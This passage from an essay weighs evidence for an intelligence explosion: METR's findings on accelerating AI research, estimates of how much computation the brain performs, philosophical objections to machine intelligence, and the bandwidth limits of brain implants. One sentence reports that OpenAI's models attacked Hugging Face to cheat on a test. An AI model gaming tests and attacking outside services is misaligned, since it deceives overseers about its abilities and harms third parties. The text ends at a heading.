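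On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood on the threshold. Five days later, the company declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, in which Anthropic said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements can both be true because one concerns a single model and the other the company's direction. But the declaration is partly a forecast, so it is weaker new evidence of a doubling than it may first appear.

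### How much faster would researchers have to be?

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works through the steps of the coding example in reverse. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence.

AI progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double in speed. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

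Cotra then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. Without more chips, labour has to grow by the square of the required speed-up, which means four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the labour required rises over time. Her rough estimate for late 2026 is ten times as much. She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, which is much more useful than giving everyone nine assistants.

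Her estimate is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but the polls are very weak evidence, and her result depends heavily on the assumption that labour can partly replace experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's equation with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so AI labour alone could never make algorithms improve three times as fast. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, either labour replaces experiments more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or AI is getting more out of the same chips. Either would weaken the strongest version of the argument that a shortage of experiments will prevent an intelligence explosion.

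### What OpenAI and Google's data suggest

In September, Ramez Naam calculated that the feedback loop would need to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. In November, his *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work.

Many forecasts extend the trend in METR's time horizon, and some influential ones imply that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take a person years. Naam finds that tasks inside AI companies are much messier than benchmark tasks and that AI can handle only far shorter ones. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

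Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. This seriously weakens any attempt to infer an intelligence explosion from test scores, because such an explosion depends on how well AI does real research. An AI system could double its rate of progress on benchmarks while its ability to manage a long research project improved much more slowly.

Naam's data don't refute METR's result, though. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not published comparable detail, and Anthropic's progress may have accelerated while OpenAI's did not. Naam also measures the length of tasks AI can complete, whereas METR measures how quickly a company improves its models, including people's contributions. Researchers might get much more done with an assistant that handles hundreds of short tasks, even if it fails at most long ones.

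### A faster pace or a rising one?

METR's study provides fairly good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, and weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. It is harder to say whether the pace will keep rising. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year until October 2025 and by 20 in the following year. If the new pace continues, the next three years will add 60 points. If the pace doubles every year, they will add 40, 80 and 160, or 280 in total. The estimate of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods, so it is equally consistent with both scenarios.

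Naam's estimate of the loop's strength concerns how much further improvement each gain produces, which can't be inferred from the current pace. If the loop is only a fifth as strong as an explosion requires, a gain of 1 leads to a further 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, totaling 1.25. If it is a tenth as strong, the total is about 1.11. AI could then be very useful to researchers without setting off an explosion. But Naam made his estimate before METR published its results, and a speed-up as large as METR's would be a reason to recalculate it.

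METR looked for anything likely to stop progress in the next twelve months, including limits on algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in the result. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell whether METR measured how well labour replaces experiments or relied on what the staff expected.

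Even without a bottleneck, an explosion might not happen, because discoveries could get harder faster than AI improves. But Cotra's argument gives some reason to expect more than a single jump. If discoveries keep getting harder and the company hires at the old rate, AI has to contribute more each year just to maintain the doubled pace. Several years at that pace would therefore show that AI's contribution was still growing, even though progress was no longer accelerating.

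If the acceleration compounds, Cotra thinks a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that the loop will not weaken as AI takes over more of the work, including work that is hard to check. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but "may be capable of it in the near future", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

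Public tests may not give much warning if this changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's evaluations of released models and conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Companies' internal records could reveal an acceleration sooner if companies let outsiders examine them regularly and more of the findings are published.

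## Does the complexity of the brain put an equal machine out of reach?

METR's evidence shows how fast AI is improving but doesn't establish how far it can go. Some skeptics believe AI will never match the human brain, because the brain is vastly more complex than anything engineers have built. If they are right, Chalmers's argument fails, because its first premise is that people will build a machine as intelligent as an average person.

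### Counting connections

The objection is strongest when it concerns the connections between nerve cells, or neurons, rather than the cells themselves. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, so each neuron has on average between 1,000 and 12,000 connections. The internet joins tens of billions of devices, but most have only one or two links at a time, so the brain has perhaps a thousand times as many connections. Synapses also change as a person learns. If intelligence depends on these connections, a machine with far fewer should not be able to match the brain.

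Neither figure is exact. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traces the neuron figure to a 2009 study of four male brains, which had between 79 and 95 billion each. Four brains are too few to give a precise average, and a later study of five women's brains found 62 to 72 billion. Goriely concludes that the average could be between 61 and 99 billion. The tenfold uncertainty about synapses matters much more to the objection.

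Comparisons between the brain and AI models usually treat a synapse as equivalent to a parameter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so the best figures come from companies that do. The largest published count for a language model released in 2026 seems to be 2.8 trillion, listed on the *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November. The table compares it with other systems.

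| System | Parameters | Synapses in the brain for each parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max (2026) | 2.4 trillion | 42 to 417 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 36 to 357 |
| Grok 5, as announced | 6 trillion | 17 to 167 |
| Persia, a test of a recommender system (2021) | 100 trillion | 1 to 10 |
| BaGuaLu (2021) | 174 trillion | 0.6 to 6 |

The figure for Qwen comes from its developer, Alibaba (2026). Elon Musk gave investors the figure for Grok 5 while the model was still in training, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*.

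The brain has tens or hundreds of times as many synapses as the language models have parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, consists mostly of 896 specialized parts called experts and activates 16 of them at a time, so it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each piece of text. Counting only the parameters in use makes the gap look even wider, but the brain doesn't use all its synapses at once either, since most neurons are silent at any given moment.

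The last two rows show that the brain does not clearly have more connections than every artificial network. *Dive into Big Model Training* (2022) notes that BaGuaLu's parameter count rivals the number of synapses in the brain. In *Persia*, Lian, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested software for training recommender systems with up to 100 trillion parameters. Recommender systems choose the videos or advertisements a user sees. Nobody thinks these systems are nearly as intelligent as people. More than 99.99 per cent of a recommender system's parameters can be in a look-up table, which holds a short list of numbers for every user and every video. That would leave fewer than 10 billion of the 100 trillion parameters for the rest of the network.

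### What the count leaves out

The number of parts in a brain is a poor guide to intelligence, even among animals. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who led the 2009 study, and her colleagues found in 2014 that an African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement. People have 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that handles most planning and language, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The arrangement of neurons clearly matters as well as their number.

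A synapse is also more complex than a parameter. A parameter is a single number, while a synapse's effect depends on its position, its recent activity and the signals arriving nearby. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed five to eight layers to predict its output to the millisecond, but only one hidden layer after they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron. This suggests that a real neuron does far more than the simple unit in an artificial network, so counting each synapse as one parameter may greatly understate the brain's complexity.

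Yet imitating something exactly can take much more computing than doing its job. Simulating the physics of every transistor in a pocket calculator would take far more computing than the arithmetic the calculator does. Some of the detail in a neuron's behaviour may likewise be noise, or a side effect of being a living cell. Beniaguev and his colleagues showed how hard it is to copy a neuron's output, but their result doesn't set a minimum on the computing an equally useful part would need.

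The count also leaves out speed. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, while the circuits in a computer chip switch billions of times a second, so one fast circuit can do the work of millions of slow ones by taking their jobs in turn. Speed doesn't add storage, because a parameter can't hold a million pieces of information at once. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that a synapse in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory, can store about 4.7 bits. At that rate the human brain could store 60 to 600 terabytes, compared with about 3 terabytes for Kimi K3.1 Pro at eight bits per parameter.

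Even so, machines with far fewer connections than the brain already beat people at many tasks. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had tens of millions of parameters, less than a millionth of the number of synapses in a player's brain. Go is a narrow skill, but language models also write, translate and program with a fraction of the brain's connections. Defenders of the objection could still say that general intelligence needs as many connections as the brain has, but they would have to explain which abilities need them and why, because the number of synapses alone doesn't show this.

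### How much computing does the brain do?

A better comparison would count the work that the brain does each second. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, measured this in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. He asked what speed would be enough to do every mental task that the brain can do. After consulting more than 30 experts, he put the most weight on an estimate that starts from the brain's cells:

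1. **Signals.** The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks a neuron most plausibly fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Between 10^13 and 10^15 signals therefore cross synapses every second.
2. **Effects of the signals.** A simple model needs about one operation to work out how a signal affects the next neuron. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
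3. **Firing.** Each of roughly 10^11 neurons also has to "decide" whether to fire. He allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s for each one, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17.
4. **Everything else.** Learning and slower chemical signals may be essential to thought, but he doubts that they would add much to the total.

The overall estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He compared it with results from other methods.

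| Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Cells and synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| The retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Neural networks that predict how the retina's cells fire | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Image-recognition networks, compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Signal traffic in the brain, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
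| An ideal computer that used only the brain's 20 watts | at most 7 × 10^21 |

An estimate based on the visual cortex shows how rough these figures are. A network that recognizes images about as well as a person needs 10^9 operations per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. Carlsmith supposes that people use about 1 per cent of the visual cortex for this, which is perhaps a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the brain, and that a network as good as a person in every respect would need 100 times as much computing. From these two assumptions, both of which he calls "very made-up", he gets 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

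The limit in the last row comes from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Carlsmith does not consider the limit a strict ceiling, because it applies to the ordinary operations of computers, and the brain might work in some other way.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. Modelling the brain would take roughly the higher figure if every neuron were as hard to model as Beniaguev and his colleagues found. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, ten thousand times the maximum in Carlsmith's main estimate.

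These figures are estimates of how much computing power would be enough, not of the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old steel bridge that someone studies to decide how many bricks a new one needs. Even a perfect answer would not rule out a better design that used fewer bricks. If his central estimate is right, the hardware needed to run a machine equal to the brain is already common. A $10,000 chip in 2020 could do about 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten would have been enough. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, comes close to 10^15 FLOP/s by itself.

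Current AI models may use even less computing power. A language model does about two operations per active parameter for each token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. A model with 104 billion active parameters would need about 10^13 FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens a second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range. Such a model can't do everything a person can, but it can do a great deal even though it seems much less complex than a brain.

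Training takes far more computing than running the finished model. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) reports an estimate by the chip company Cerebras that a thousand of its largest machines would need about a year to train a network with as many parameters as the brain has synapses. The paper puts the cost of leasing the machines at $1.6 billion, which is expensive but well within reach of a large company. But the estimate covers only the size of the network and assumes about as much training text as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. Nobody knows whether the result would be anywhere near as capable as a person. Carlsmith likewise warns that fast enough hardware does not mean such a system will arrive soon, because the right software may be very hard to create.

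### Does AI have to copy the brain?

The objection from complexity can mean three different things:

- Scientists will not be able to copy a human brain any time soon.
- AI can match the brain only by copying it.
- No computer can match the brain, whatever its design.

Copying the brain is known to be difficult. In a 2008 issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on the Singularity, the science journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists had not cracked the "neural code", the rules by which electrical pulses in the brain become perceptions, memories and decisions, and that enthusiasts for the Singularity had badly underestimated the problem. A contributor to Edge's *What Have You Changed Your Mind About?* (2008) was cautiously optimistic that scientists would crack the code within a few decades. Almost two decades later, neuroscientists can read some information from brain activity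 but still have no general account of the code.

The IEEE Spectrum issue also covered an ambitious project to map the human brain, which was then "just gathering steam". A complete map of the connections between neurons is called a connectome. Researchers finished the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In 2025 Berg and colleagues published one for the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly.

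Mammalian brains are much harder to map. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large as that sample, and a human brain has at least 190,000 times as many synapses. Storage alone would be a serious problem. When Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped about a cubic millimetre of human cortex in 2024, the images took up 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, a whole human brain would need about 1.7 billion terabytes.

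A connectome also lacks information that a working copy of a brain would need. It shows which neurons connect, but leaves out much of how strongly they affect one another and how chemicals spread through the tissue and change their behaviour. Scientists have had the worm's wiring for forty years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does. But in 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fruit fly's connectome to build a simulation with very simple model neurons. It correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting sugar and extending the mouthparts to feed. This supports Carlsmith's view that a useful model can leave out most of a neuron's detail, at least for simple behaviour in a small brain.

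Horgan's argument therefore counts heavily against predictions that people will soon upload their minds to computers, but it counts against AGI only if AI has to copy the brain. Allen and Greaves's complexity brake has the same weakness. Today's AI systems might still stop short of the human level, but their success so far shows that many human abilities do not require a copy of the brain.

### Could any computer match it?

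Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, first grants that a powerful enough computer could in principle do any mental task the brain can. Several philosophers deny this, or deny that a computer that did these tasks would have a mind. Only the first denial counts against an intelligence explosion, because Good's loop depends on what machines can do.

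The philosopher J. R. Lucas made an argument of this kind in 1961, based on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. The theorem applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules, F, that is strong enough for basic arithmetic and that a computer could follow. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "F contains no proof of this statement". If F contained a proof of G, G would be false and F would have proved a falsehood. So F contains no proof of G, and G is true. Lucas argued that a machine that follows F can never prove G, but a human mathematician can see that G is true. Since this works for any F, he concluded, the human mind can't be a machine.

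The main reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published a year earlier, is that the mathematician knows less than Lucas supposes. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that F is consistent. If F described all the reasoning of a human brain, it would be enormously complicated, and nobody could be sure that it contained no contradiction. The logician Gottlob Frege's axioms for arithmetic were much simpler, and he thought they were obviously sound until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in them in 1902.

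The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. He proposed that the brain uses physical processes that no computer can simulate, and with the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff he suggested that these occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that the quantum states they proposed would break down within about 10^-13 seconds, far too quickly to affect a neuron. Hameroff and others disputed his assumptions, but there is still no good evidence that the brain does anything a computer can't simulate.

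Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would not clearly rule out an intelligence explosion. It shows at most that for each machine there are truths that people can recognize but the machine can't prove. Designing a better neural network does not seem to depend on recognizing such truths. Gödel's theorem also has not prevented machines from doing advanced mathematics, as OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem suggests.

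John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules are so good that people outside think a native speaker wrote the replies, yet the person understands none of the conversation. The best-known reply is that the person is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rule book and work outdoors, and would still not understand Chinese. Philosophers continue to disagree about the argument.

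An intelligence explosion doesn't depend on whether Searle is right, because he assumes that the room's replies are perfect. If the room could also produce a better rule book, and a room using that book could produce a still better one, Good's loop would have begun, whether or not anything in the room understood it.

The same goes for consciousness. In the IEEE Spectrum issue, the neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) predicted that people would eventually create artificial consciousness, though perhaps not as popular scenarios suggest. They later argued that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly. But that simulation would still be as good as a person at designing computers. In Mind Matters News' *The Singularity — When We Merge With AI — Won't Happen*, the computer scientist Erik Larson objects that a calculator is unbeatable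 at arithmetic but has no feelings, and that it is a philosophical error to think a machine becomes alive once it is smart enough. He is right that intelligence and feeling are different, but this only counts against versions of the Singularity that require machines to "wake up", as Vinge's did. Larson also doubts that machines could have motives that conflict with ours, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a test, whether or not they were alive.

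In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that expert human performance depends mostly on skill, not knowledge of facts and rules. An experienced driver, for example, doesn't look up a rule for each bend in the road. He added that people see which facts matter in a situation because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, while a program would need further rules to decide which of its rules applied. This was a powerful criticism of the AI of the time, which relied on explicit facts and rules, and the field's later difficulties largely confirmed it.

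This argument applies much less well to neural networks, which learn from examples rather than from rules written by their developers. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart acknowledged the difference in the 1980s, though they doubted that networks without human bodies and needs would generalize as people do. Language models have since learned a good deal of the everyday knowledge that Dreyfus thought machines would lack. His point about the body is stronger for physical skills, such as plumbing or nursing, than for AI research, which people mostly do at a computer.

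The most thorough recent argument is in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can model a complex system accurately enough to reproduce its behaviour. In a complex system, such as the weather or an economy, the parts keep affecting one another in new ways, so past data do not represent the future. They conclude that no computer can have intelligence like ours, because the human brain is a complex system. For example, they argue that machines will never master human conversation, because any conversation can go somewhere no earlier one has gone.

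The weak step in the argument is the assumption that a machine must model the brain to do what the brain does. To predict exactly what a particular person will say next, a machine might need an impossibly good model of that person's brain. But to take part in a conversation, it only has to give one of many sensible replies. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months after the book came out. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a character, the judges picked it as the person 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a longer conversation would reveal the difference. That may be true, but researchers would have to establish such a limit by experiment, because it doesn't follow from mathematics.

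### Which abilities are still missing?

Critics who don't claim that machines can never match the brain often point to things that AI still can't do. The most frequent example in 2026 is learning continually from experience. A new employee makes mistakes, remembers them and is much better at the job six months later. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, as Riemer and Peter pointed out. Developers could keep training the model, but networks trained on new material tend to lose some of what they learned before. Researchers have studied this problem, called "catastrophic forgetting", since the 1980s.

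A model can partly make up for this by using whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives a window of a million tokens, or very roughly 750,000 words, enough for several long novels. A system can also save notes and read them later. But a model that starts each task from the same fixed parameters has to rely on the notes every time, and reading notes about a job is not the same as having become good at it.

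The lack of continual learning is a real difference from the brain, but it need not prevent an explosion, because in Good's loop each machine designs a better successor. A developer can train each new model on what people have learned from using the last. If a new model is ready every month or two, as at Anthropic between July and October 2026, the lack of continual learning slows the loop without stopping it. It would matter more in work where the important lessons are specific to one laboratory or customer and never reach the developer.

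AI also needs far more examples than people do. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organizers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on similar amounts of text. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, about a hundred thousand times as much. A developer only has to train a model once, since it can then be copied any number of times. But needing so many examples is a serious handicap in sciences where each one comes from a slow or expensive experiment.

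Naam and METR pointed to gaps in AI's ability to handle long, messy projects and choose research questions. These gaps matter more to an intelligence explosion than the number of synapses in the brain, because AI would have to take over this work. They are also much easier to test. Researchers could give new models the same long projects each year and see how often people still have to step in.

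## Does a Singularity require people to merge with computers?

On most definitions, a Singularity could happen without people merging with computers. In a merger, though, people could supply the abilities that AI still lacks. Vinge thought that close links between people and computers might lead to superhuman intelligence more easily than AI alone, and Kurzweil expects humans and machines to become one.

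### Two separate claims

Good's argument requires only a machine that can design better machines. Vinge lists intimate links between people and computers as one of four routes to the Singularity, so any of the other three would be enough. Only Kurzweil includes merging in the definition. In his 2005 book, he describes the Singularity as the culmination of people's merger with their technology, and in his 2024 book, he uses the term for the direct connection of human brains with AI.

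Good's explosion does not require people to merge with computers. If AI systems took over AI research and went from the human level to superintelligence in two years, the explosion would have happened even if they ran in data centres, people talked to them through screens, and nobody had an implant.

Suppose instead that by 2045 a billion people have implants that connect them to AI assistants, but the returns ratio for AI research is 0.75, so progress keeps slowing. Human life might be very different, and the Singularity would have arrived by Kurzweil's later definition, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

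A writer for Discover proposed redefining the Singularity as a gradual process in which computers do more and more of what human minds do badly. The article cited Advanced Chess as evidence, because a person with a computer played far better than either alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Chess is a narrow game, but its history suggests that a partnership can be valuable for some years and then stop mattering as the machine improves.

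Either event could still help cause the other. Researchers with enhanced brains might develop AI faster, or a superintelligence might solve the engineering problems that prevent merging. In the second case, merging would result from the explosion, so it could not have been a condition for it.

### Kurzweil's nanobots

In Kurzweil's 2005 book, merging with computers relies on nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell. They would reach the brain through its capillaries and exchange signals with neurons and with computers outside the body. They could replace the signals from a person's senses with those of a virtual world. The next step would be uploading, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run the person's mind on a computer. Kurzweil expected the nanobots in the late 2020s and uploading in the late 2030s.

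In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still predicts the nanobots but now expects them in the 2030s. They would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to remote computers that would act as additional layers. His main argument is that as our ancestors evolved, a larger neocortex gave them language, art and science, but the skull limited how far it could grow. Artificial layers would have no such limit. He also argues that people already use their phones as an extension of their minds, so a direct connection would continue an existing trend. He expects the connection to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

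The evolutionary argument makes it plausible that more cortex would be useful, but not that an adult could use it. An adult's brain would have to learn to work with new layers, whereas a child's brain develops with all its layers in place.

Kurzweil's own figure also suggests that merging would contribute little to an intelligence explosion. If the combined mind were a million times as powerful as the original brain, that brain would supply about a millionth of its power. Machines would do almost all the thinking, and could presumably do it nearly as well without the person.

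### Linden's reply

In *The Singularity is Far*, Linden (2011), a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, agrees that the mind resides entirely in the nervous system and that computers, brain scanners and DNA sequencers have improved exponentially. But he denies that understanding of the brain has kept up with them, and he thinks Kurzweil confuses collecting data with understanding it. Biologists sequenced the human genome and learned, for example, that people have fewer genes than expected, but nobody could look at the sequence and see what makes humans unique. A map of where almost every gene is active in the mouse brain has likewise been very useful but has led to few sudden insights.

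Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*, replies that scientists might be able to scan a brain and reproduce it in a computer without knowing how it works. This is possible in principle and a fair answer to Linden's general point. But scientists would still have to know which details to record, and a wiring diagram has not been enough to reproduce even a worm's nervous system.

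Linden's objections to the nanobots are more concrete. Kurzweil's robots would be seven thousandths of a millimetre across, about half the width of a typical neuron's cell body. That is more than a hundred times the width of the gaps between brain cells, and those gaps are filled with vital structures. The robots would also need a power source and a way to evade the cells that attack foreign bodies in the brain, and they would have to work without disturbing the activity they were there to measure.

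A nanobot could avoid pushing through brain tissue by staying in the capillaries, since most neurons are within a few hundredths of a millimetre of one. But it would then have to exchange signals with neurons through the vessel wall, and because it would be rigid and at least as wide as many capillaries, it could block them.

Linden disputes Kurzweil's dates, but he doesn't consider any of these problems unsolvable in principle, and he expects neuroscientists to explain the brain eventually. If he is right, merging will take much longer than Kurzweil thinks, but AI systems in a data centre could improve one another in the meantime.

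### Implants in late 2026

Today's brain-computer interfaces require surgery. The best known is the N1 from Neuralink, which Musk co-founded in 2016. It has 1,024 electrodes, about one for every 84 million neurons, on flexible threads that a robot inserts into the brain. Software translates the signals into commands for a computer.

Neuralink gave its first patient a brain implant in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). On 25 November 2026 the company announced that it had worked with more than 30 people and that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved its first pivotal trial, a study that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, stresses that the agency has not approved the implant itself. The participants have paralysis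 or severe speech problems, mostly from spinal injuries or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

The results are impressive for them. Tesla Mag reports that several participants control a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, which Neuralink says is the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. Others type up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These are the company's own figures. In a 2026 test by BrainGate, an academic research group, a user typed 22 words a minute, according to Live in the Future.

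Brain-computer interfaces have improved more slowly than some enthusiasts expected. Nordmann discussed two early measurements of their data rate. Extending them to 2026 gives 230 bits a minute if growth is linear and 128 million if it is exponential. Neuralink's best cursor users reach about 600. The methods of measurement differ, but not by enough to explain the gap between 600 and 128 million.

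Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that one participant has also used an implant to give orders to an AI agent, Musk's Grok, and to phone his wife with a synthetic voice. Neuralink tried these prototypes with a single person and has published no detailed data on their speed or accuracy. The link to Grok gives a man who can't speak roughly what other people get from a microphone, which is not the merger Kurzweil describes.

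### Ten bits per second

Musk has said that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people live in symbiosis with AI. He has also said that fingers are too slow for this and that "we have a bandwidth problem." In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, a paper in *Neuron*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that the mind is the slow part.

They estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of about a thousand possibilities. A skilled typist copies 120 words a minute, or two a second. An average word has five characters, and each character carries only about one bit, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before. The typist's rate is therefore

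2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count, because they make no difference to the text.

To check whether their fingers slow people down, Zheng and Meister looked at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second, with hardly any movement. A memory champion memorizing the order of a shuffled deck of cards managed 17.7 bits per second, and another memorizing binary digits managed 4.9.

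The same conversion shows how implants compare with ordinary communication.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant, intended handwriting (2021) | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant, intended typing (BrainGate, 2026) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Implant, imagined typing (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Implant, intended speech (2023) | 62 | 5.2 |
| Skilled typist | 120 | 10 |
| Speaker giving a presentation | 160 | 13 |

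The fastest implant in the table also got almost a quarter of the words wrong when it could choose from a large vocabulary.

Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes were used, and say he might as well use a telephone. They use the term "Musk illusion" for people's feeling that they have far more to express than they can say aloud. People could think any of a thousand things in the next second, so they feel as if they could think them all at once.

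The implants in the table are still slower than speech, so they don't test this prediction. If rates level off near those of fast speakers as the devices improve, that would support the prediction. A user who regularly composed 1,000 words a minute would refute it.

The estimate of 10 bits per second is approximate. The paper's survey ranges from about 5 to 50 and includes a rate of 39 for speech, from a study of 17 languages, which is three times the paper's figure for English. Much of that difference comes from how far each calculation accounts for listeners' ability to predict a word from its context. But even 50 would be tiny compared with what the senses take in, since the cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

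Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told Zimmer (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Conscious tasks matter most to Musk's plan, because people don't need a faster connection to a computer for unconscious ones such as keeping their balance.

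Matt Angle raises another objection in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He runs Paradromics, which makes implants, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a number plate even though the number contains little information. Detecting a slow stream of decisions may likewise require many electrodes. He also argues that people want to see and move, not only to receive descriptions and issue commands. Both points are good reasons to build better implants, but neither is evidence that a healthy person with an implant would think or communicate much faster.

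Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious. All the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought inside the brain. Jiang expects real gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer mistakes, and then diminishing returns. A device might detect words that a person is still considering or has decided not to say, so the person would still have to choose which words to send. Jiang also doubts that skills could be downloaded, because a skilled pianist's brain activity depends on that pianist's hands, muscles and years of practice, and would not fit anyone else's.

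If the estimate is roughly right, a person connected to a superintelligence could choose among about a thousand options each second. That might be enough to supervise the superintelligence, but hardly enough to take part in its thinking. Kurzweil could answer that artificial layers of cortex would remove this limit. Zheng and Meister can't rule this out, since they admit that nobody knows what causes the limit. But if the new layers also made the decisions, it would be unclear what the original brain still contributed.

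### Would the merged person be the same person?

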